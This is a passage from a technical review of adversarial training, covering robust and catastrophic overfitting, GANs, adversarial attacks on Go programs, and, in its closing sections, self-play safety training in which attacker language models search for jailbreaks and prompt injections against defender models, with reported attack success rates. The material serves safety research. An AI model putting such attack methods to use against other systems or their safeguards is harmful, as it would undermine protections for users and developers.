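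Liu, Salzmann and colleagues also bound how often gradients larger than $\gamma\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ can occur late in training. They give the bound as $4/(\gamma^2-2\gamma+4)$, but the last step of their proof supports only the weaker $4/(\gamma-2)^2$. For $\gamma=6$, the two bounds are 14% and 25%.

Their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. During the first 2,000 updates, a larger $\varepsilon$ gave smaller gradients, and the parameters stayed near their starting values for longer. During the last 2,000, it gave larger gradients. The researchers also moved the trained weights a short way in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found. These were nearly the same when the direction was random, but very different along the direction in which the loss curved most. This supports the idea that switches between perturbations cause much of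 the curvature.

The remedy is to start training with $\varepsilon=0$ and raise it gradually. In the linear schedule for MNIST, $\varepsilon$ reaches its target of 0.4 halfway through training and then stays there. Training therefore ends on the same objective as it would without the schedule.

Narrow LeNets failed to converge when trained at a constant $\varepsilon=0.4$ but gave competitive results with the gradual schedule. This happened with four and eight filters in the convolutional layers, and again with eight and sixteen. The LeNets have the same layer sizes as the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose smallest versions gave every image the same label. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had picked the learning rate that worked best for constant $\varepsilon$, so the comparison did not favour the schedule.

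So these networks could represent a more robust solution than the one that standard training reached. Capacity may still matter, since an even smaller network might fail under any schedule. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues suggest that narrow ReLU networks often get stuck because every unit in some layer becomes inactive on all the training images. The output is then constant, so perturbations have no effect on it, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers.

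In larger networks, the schedule helped much less. For ResNet-18, the linear schedule lowered robust test error under PGD from 55.00% to 53.46%. Resetting the learning rate twice during training and combining the three resulting networks lowered it to 48.98% without the schedule and 48.60% with it, so most of the improvement came from the resets and the combination. The VGG network did slightly worse with one of the schedules under one attack (58.88% error compared with 58.65%), although Liu, Salzmann and colleagues describe the schedules as better in all cases. These figures are all test errors, so they do not show whether the schedule lowered the robust training loss on CIFAR-10.

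Liu, Salzmann and colleagues also argue that ResNet-18 is better parameterised for robustness than VGG, because it has fewer parameters and a lower robust error (by 1.2 points under PGD with constant $\varepsilon$). However, they trained VGG with Adam and ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent, so either the optimiser or the architecture could explain the difference.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. Robust test error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose for the rest of training, while the training loss kept falling. The table gives their results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

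| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point in training. Even so, an 8-point increase on CIFAR-10 is larger than many of the differences between architectures. Smoother learning-rate schedules and changes in network size did not prevent the increase.

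Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of some training methods. Stopped at its best point, plain PGD training had an error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 43.4% originally reported for TRADES. Early stopping can also change comparisons of architectures. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, the GELU network had a lower test error than the ReLU network at the end of training, but a higher one with early stopping.

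Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, offer an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel. Let $X$ be the training images, $y$ their labels and $K$ the kernel matrix at the start of training. For a very wide network and the squared loss, they derive the output after training for a time $t$:

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

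In ordinary training, $\Xi(t)$ is $t$ times the identity matrix. In adversarial training, it makes the network fit some images faster than others, and this is the only effect of the attack. As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes in both cases, so both kinds of training end with the same function.

Suppose two images do not affect each other's outputs, and the attack makes the network fit one of them three times as fast as the other. If the slower image's error shrinks like $e^{-t}$, then at $t=0.5$ the faster image has 22% of its starting error left and the slower one has 61%. By $t=10$ both are below 0.01%, and the difference has disappeared. In this theory, early stopping works because it preserves the difference.

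The theory relies on strong simplifications. It replaces the perturbation limit with an attack that runs for a fixed time, computes the attack's direction from the untrained network, and computes the parameter gradients from the unaltered images. The argument that robustness disappears also assumes small perturbations.

Real networks do not lose all their robustness. After long training, the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues still labelled almost half the attacked images correctly. Their kernels also change during training. Li, Li and colleagues tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 on 500 images in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023). The kernel changed quickly over about the first ten passes through the data, then hardly at all until the learning rate fell at the hundredth pass.

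### Flat minima and new images

Another explanation is that some solutions are flatter than others, so a small mismatch between the training and test losses does less harm. Stutz and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights $w$ in random directions:

$$\mathbb E_\nu\big[L_{\text{rob}}(w+\nu)\big]-L_{\text{rob}}(w).$$

Here $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust loss on test images, and the random shift $\nu$ may change each layer by up to half the layer's size. A small value means a flat minimum.

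Scaling the allowed shift to each layer matters. When Stutz and colleagues scaled one trained network up, its largest second derivative fell from 1,990 to 505, and when they scaled it down, the value rose to 7,936. Its robustness stayed the same in both cases. This weakens another finding of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, that minima become sharper as $\varepsilon$ grows, because their measure also depends on the scale of the weights.

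Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, prove the same effect, but only for a very special case. They assume that the gradient of the loss is zero for each training image separately. With their formulas, this happens only if the attack moves every image exactly onto the decision boundary, along the direction of the weights. They also saw sharper minima at larger $\varepsilon$ in experiments with ResNet-18.

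Across the networks that Stutz and colleagues tested, flatter minima tended to have lower robust test loss. The correlation was 0.85 when they measured flatness by moving the weights in a random direction, and 0.54 when they used the most damaging direction. Minima also became sharper during robust overfitting, so stopping early gave a flatter point from the same run.

Flatness may not be the cause, because many of the methods that gave flat minima also kept the network from fitting the training images closely. One of them, adversarial weight perturbation, computes each update at weights shifted to raise the loss. Its robust training error was higher than that of standard adversarial training (43.1% compared with 10.7%), but its test error was lower (54.3% compared with 62.8%).

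Flatness also does not explain the effect of the activation function. On the random-direction measure, standard training with ReLU scored 1.21 and the three smooth activations scored between 1.55 and 1.71. The smooth activations had slightly lower test errors even though their minima were sharper. Most of the other comparisons changed the training method and kept ResNet-18, so they provide little evidence about architecture.

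### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a single-step attack can switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against FGSM with $\varepsilon=8/255$. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, its accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images, while its accuracy under PGD collapsed. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes resistant only to the attack used in training. The failure affects training images as well as new ones, unlike robust overfitting, which is specific to new images.

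*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) compared several training attacks on the same architecture. The table gives accuracies on test images.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% |

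The network trained against plain FGSM has by far the highest accuracy under FGSM, so training found a very good solution to the surrogate problem rather than getting stuck at a poor one. That solution is useless against a stronger attack. FGSM underestimates this network's robust test error by 78.4 points.

FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss. Suppose the loss at a fraction $s$ of the full perturbation is $4s(1-s)$. The slope at $s=0$ is 4, so FGSM takes the full step to $s=1$, where the loss is zero. An attack with smaller steps stops near $s=\tfrac12$, where the loss is 1. The network's apparent robustness to FGSM is therefore another case of gradient masking.

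The straight-line prediction at $s=1$ would be 4, so its error there is 4. Li and Yu measured this error during training and found that it jumped just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. Penalizing this error prevented the collapse, and single-step training then reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The architecture could therefore represent a robust solution even without the penalty.

Several things influence when the collapse happens:

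- **The attack's step size.** In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), larger steps made a collapse more likely in ResNet-18. Networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.
- **The data.** Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, brought on the collapse by adding features to the images that help to identify the class but are not enough for robustness.
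- **The layer.** *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) finds that the early layers of a network change sooner and more severely than the later ones. Perturbing the weights by different amounts in different layers prevented the collapse and added 7% to the training time of FGSM.

There is some evidence that architecture matters too. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that WideResNet-34-10 needed a stronger setting of the paper's remedy than PreAct ResNet-18. It suggests that wider networks are more vulnerable to a large weight update because they have more filters. But the two networks also differ in depth, and the strength of the remedy is only an indirect measure of when the collapse would occur.

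### Random seeds and paths between solutions

The same architecture can reach different solutions from different random starting weights. When Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained networks with constant $\varepsilon$ and no resets, the standard deviation of robust error under PGD across runs was 0.08 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.43 for VGG and 0.89 for LeNet on MNIST. A difference of several points between two CIFAR-10 networks is therefore unlikely to be due to the seed. But two runs with the same error may still misclassify different images.

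The seed matters much more when training is close to failing. Fu and Wang adversarially trained networks of different depths on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, running each depth three times. With $\varepsilon=4/255$, fully connected networks with three layers reached a robust accuracy of about 31%. Those with eight and ten layers scored exactly 10% in every run, which is the accuracy of a network that gives every image the same label.

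For convolutional networks with eight convolutional layers, the mean was 12.68% and the standard deviation 4.64 points. If no run scored below 10%, two runs must have scored 10% and the third about 18%. Apparently only one run learned anything, although the runs may also have used different random subsets of the data. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues saw similar variation when they gradually raised the learning rate instead of $\varepsilon$. At the higher learning rates, some of the five runs did well and others did not converge.

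Researchers can also ask whether two solutions lie in the same valley. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues took pairs of networks trained from different starting weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$, and joined them by a curve. For MNIST the curve was

$$(1-t)^2\theta_0+2t(1-t)\hat\theta+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

They trained the middle point $\hat\theta$ to minimize the average robust loss along the curve. For CIFAR-10 they used a more flexible curve with three such points. In ordinary training and with small $\varepsilon$, they easily found curves along which the loss stayed low. With larger $\varepsilon$, the loss rose between the two ends.

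This suggests that robust solutions are more isolated from one another, but a low-loss path may still exist. The search allowed only one kind of curve, and finding $\hat\theta$ is a robust training problem that becomes harder as $\varepsilon$ grows. A barrier also doesn't indicate how good the solutions on either side are. They can be equally good, and may even be the same function with its hidden units in a different order.

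### Tests that isolate the effect of training

A fair comparison would first measure each architecture's robust training loss with a strong attack, over many seeds. If two architectures reach the same training loss but differ on test images, they differ in generalisation. Stutz and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between training methods. Standard adversarial training and a version that averages the weights during training had robust training errors of 10.7% and 10.0%, but test errors of 62.8% and 60.0%. However, matching errors is less strict than matching losses, and both networks had the same architecture, ResNet-18.

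If the training losses differ, the next step is to look for a better solution within the weaker architecture. The gradual increase in $\varepsilon$ did this for the narrow LeNets. Another way is to remove weights or units from a large robust network until it is as small as the one that failed. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues cite earlier work that obtained small robust networks this way.

Testing with stronger attacks is the easiest check to add, and many studies already use AutoAttack or Square Attack on test images. Running these attacks on the training images too would show whether a low training loss is real or a result of gradient masking.

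A researcher can test whether extra width helps training escape a poor solution by splitting the hidden units of a trained narrow network, as described earlier, to create a wide network that computes the same function. If further adversarial training improves only the wide network, its additional parameters caused the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with ordinary training, where splitting a unit at a minimum made it possible to reduce the loss further. In adversarial training, the narrow LeNets would be good candidates for the test. Results with the gradual schedule already show that they can represent a better solution, so an improvement after widening would be hard to attribute to capacity alone. But if a narrow network is stuck because a whole layer is inactive, copies of its units will be inactive too. The wide network would then need new units with random incoming weights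 and outgoing weights of zero.

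## What changes when the adversary is a network too?

In adversarial training, the adversary is a search procedure that finds new perturbations for every batch and keeps nothing afterwards. In other min-max problems, the adversary is itself a neural network, with parameters $\phi$ that carry over from one step to the next. This lets it build on attacks that worked before, but the two players can also cycle instead of converging, as they do in the game $xy$. The adversary's architecture also limits which weaknesses it can find.

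The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic data, usually images. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator gives each image a score. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator to reduce the difference between the scores.

### What a limited adversary misses

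Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed a GAN with a linear discriminator. Write $\bar x$ for the mean of the real data, $\bar g(\theta)$ for the mean of the generator's outputs and $w$ for the discriminator's weights. The payoff is

$$w\cdot\big(\bar x-\bar g(\theta)\big)-\tfrac12\|w\|^2.$$

The discriminator's best reply is $w=\bar x-\bar g(\theta)$, which gives a payoff of $\tfrac12\|\bar x-\bar g(\theta)\|^2$. Any generator whose mean equals $\bar x$ therefore forms a saddle point with $w=0$.

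Suppose half the real data points are $-1$ and half are $1$. A generator that always outputs 0 has the right mean, so it is a perfect solution to this game, even though it never produces a realistic point. If the discriminator gets a second weight that multiplies $x^2$, it can detect the difference, because the mean of $x^2$ is 1 for the real data and 0 for the generated data. The worst-case payoff rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and the old solution is no longer a saddle point. The larger discriminator still cannot detect a generator that outputs 0 three quarters of the time and $-2$ and $2$ one eighth of the time each.

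Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis measure how far two networks are from a saddle point by the Nash gap,

$$\max_{\phi'}f(\theta,\phi')-\min_{\theta'}f(\theta',\phi).$$

The gap is the total that the players could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other did not change. The adversary's best reply must have the chosen architecture. For a generator that always outputs 0 and a discriminator whose weights are all zero, the gap is 0 in the original game and $\tfrac12$ in the game with the extra weight. A saddle point therefore guarantees robustness only against adversaries that the architecture allows.

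### Width and convergence in GANs

Balaji and colleagues proved that simultaneous GDA finds a saddle point of the game with the linear discriminator if the generator is wide enough. Their generator has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed random output weights. Write $r=\bar x-\bar g(\theta)$ for the error in the mean and $J$ for the Jacobian of $\bar g$. With step sizes $\eta$ for the generator and $\mu$ for the discriminator, one step gives approximately

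$$r'=r-\eta JJ^\top w,\qquad w'=(1-\mu)w+\mu r.$$

The penalty $-\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ produces the factor $1-\mu$, which damps the outward spiral seen in $xy$. The error then shrinks exponentially as long as $JJ^\top$ stays full rank, which the generator's width ensures.

For $m$ outputs and $s$ random inputs, the theorem requires a width of order $m\,s^4(\log s)^3$. Its bound on the probability of failure includes the term $(n+5)e^{-m/1500}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For outputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image ($m=3{,}072$), this term exceeds 1 with three or more training examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any width.

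Balaji and colleagues also trained two standard convolutional designs, DCGAN and a residual GAN, on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They varied the number of filters per layer and measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares features of real and generated images and is lower for better generators. The distance fell as width increased up to about 64 filters for DCGAN and 128 for the residual GAN, then levelled off. Wider networks also trained faster and more stably, and the gap between training and test scores did not grow.

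These experiments widened the generator and discriminator together, so the improvement could come from a generator that can represent more, a discriminator that detects more flaws, or easier training.

### Rotation and curvature in trained GANs

Two networks can produce images that score well without having reached a saddle point. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines the end points of training directly. It joins the gradients of the two players' losses into one vector $v$, which depends on both networks' parameters.

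To detect rotation, Berard and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between $v$ and a straight line from the initial parameters to the best ones found in training. If the parameters are only attracted to the end point, the cosine changes sign there. If they circle it, $v$ is at right angles to the line except close to the end point, where the cosine has a bump. The researchers also computed eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $v$. Positive real parts indicate attraction, and imaginary parts indicate rotation.

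They measured curvature by computing the largest eigenvalues of each player's own second-derivative matrix, with the other player held fixed. At a local saddle point, neither player's loss can curve downwards in any direction.

Their small example shows why a stable end point can fail this test. The generator has parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the discriminator has $\phi$, and their losses are

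$$L_G=(\theta_2-\phi\theta_1-1)^2-\tfrac12(\theta_1+\phi\theta_2-1)^2,\qquad L_D=\phi\,(5\theta_1+4\theta_2-9).$$

All gradients are zero at $\theta_1=\theta_2=1$, $\phi=0$. With $\phi$ fixed, the generator could lower its loss by changing $\theta_1$. But when $\theta_1$ moves, the discriminator responds by changing $\phi$, and the generator's loss rises instead. The eigenvalues are about $0.18$ and $0.41\pm3.27i$. All the real parts are positive, so training that starts near this point spirals into it if the steps are small.

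Berard and colleagues tested two common GAN objectives on a simple two-peaked distribution, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every combination of objective and dataset showed rotation. The generator always ended at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a minimum, and in one CIFAR-10 run the discriminator did too. The networks still scored well on the usual measures of image quality. In one run on the two-peaked distribution, some eigenvalues had negative real parts, so the end point was not stable, but the generator performed about as well as at a stable point.

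One direction of downward curvature for the minimiser is enough to rule out a local saddle point, so that conclusion is solid. The evidence for stability is weaker, because the researchers computed only the largest eigenvalues and could have missed one with a small negative real part. In a game with a single payoff, a stable point with downward curvature for the minimiser can still be a local minimax point, like the origin of $-x^2+5xy-y^2$. Checking whether a point is local minimax would also require the mixed second derivatives.

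### New adversaries against Go programs

Image quality is an average measure, so a GAN can do well on it without being robust. Go provides a stricter test because one player's win is the other's loss, perfect strategies exist, and an adversary's win rate directly measures a program's weakness.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with a search over possible moves. "Visits" measure how much it searches before each move, and KataGo plays better than any human with about 64 visits or more. Earlier work found an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can beat that adversary. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a loop of stones, then capturing the loop because KataGo incorrectly evaluates the danger to it.

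Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions that contain such loops.
- **Alternating training.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
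- **A different architecture.** They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play, in which a program plays against itself.

They then froze each defended program and trained adversaries against it.

| Defence | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks (December 2023) | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
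| Known attacks (December 2023) | Loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks (May 2024) | Loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Alternating training | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Alternating training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Alternating training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence that used known attacks worked against those attacks. In alternating training, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, at 256 visits. But a separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, found another version of the loop attack.

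If the players take each colour equally often, a player at equilibrium wins at least half its games on average, whatever the opponent does. Most of the win rates in the table therefore rule out an equilibrium. The 42% alone does not, but it is still a poor result for KataGo because these adversaries are weak players apart from their one trick.

More search by the defender reduced the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. This may overstate the defender's robustness, since training an adversary against a defender that searches more takes a lot of compute. The last adversary of the alternating series still won often at 65,536 visits.

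Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, which may leave a program stuck in "local equilibria". The program's opponent in self-play is a copy that evaluates loops wrongly in the same way, so the copy may never exploit the error.

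The experiments do not show whether these networks could represent a fully robust strategy. They can learn the right response to each known attack, but no one has found parameters that handle them all at once. The failure could therefore come from the architecture, from training or from too narrow a range of attacks.

### The safety claim for self-play between language models

Developers also use self-play to make language models safer. An attacking model writes prompts meant to make a defending model give harmful answers, and a third model judges the result. In an idealised version of this game, the defender's reward is $-1$ for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker tries to minimise it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at a Nash equilibrium of this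 version, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send only that prompt and keep the defender's reward at $-1$, so the equilibrium reward must be $-1$. But a defender that refuses every request would receive at least 0. The defender would gain by switching, so the players were not at equilibrium.

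This argument needs an attacker that can send any prompt, a defender that can refuse everything without a negative reward, and a judge that recognises unsafe answers. The defender must also always give the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random.

A game with two prompts shows why randomness matters. The best safe answer to prompt A is a refusal worth 0, and the best answer to prompt B is a helpful one worth 1. Suppose the attacker always sends A. The defender refuses A, but if it received B, it would give the helpful answer half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half. The average reward on B is 0, the same as on A, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to B. The defender never receives B, so it gains nothing by improving its answer. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would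 sometimes answer B unsafely.

*MAGIC* (2026) avoids this problem by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer with a non-negative reward, safety follows from the definition alone. The difficulty is then in training the defender to answer well on prompts it has not seen.

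Unlike the idealised game, the one Liu, Jiang and colleagues use in training also penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything is useless. They treat this as a constraint on the defender and argue that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the constraint forbids it. The proof would instead need a permitted defender that is safe on every prompt and still answers harmless ones, which a given network may not be able to represent.

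When a single network plays both roles, following different instructions in each, a change to its parameters can affect both players at once. Training could therefore stop at a point where the two players' gradients cancel out, even though neither is zero and the point is not an equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, instead train a separate attacker, which developers can reuse to test other models.

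### Does self-play training reach an equilibrium?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Late in training, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but other attackers succeeded much more often. The table gives the success rates of three automated attacks on Qwen2.5 models before and after self-play. X-Teaming holds a conversation over several turns, while PAIR and AutoDAN refine a single prompt.

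| Model size (parameters) | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

The X-Teaming results do not contradict the theorem, because the game allows only one prompt. PAIR and AutoDAN stayed within that limit and still succeeded in 10% to 45% of cases. These tests used a different judge from the one used in training, but unless the two judges often disagree, the defenders had not reached the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

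Self-play still helped more than training on fixed attacks. The 14-billion-parameter model originally gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in a benchmark. Training on fixed attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. The attacker also used more varied tactics when its opponent changed. When it trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

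The attacker and defender need to be reasonably well matched. If every attack fails, the attacker gets little information about which attempts were better. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance so that the defender does not dominate.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the largest published experiment of this kind. The researchers trained an attacker mainly to find prompt injections, instructions planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders at once. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

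During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a type of attack, then rose again when the attacker found a new one. Despite these swings, later attackers did better against nearly all versions of the defender. If the players had been cycling through the same strategies, as they can in theory, later attackers should have lost their advantage over some earlier defenders. In the alternating Go training, too, each side could beat its opponent's earlier versions. Both experiments therefore show progress, but neither shows that the players reached an equilibrium.

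OpenAI then used the attacker's prompts to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios held out from training, fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, but the model had already trained on attacks from this same attacker. On held-out attacks and kinds of task, the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". A harder test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it, as in the Go experiments.
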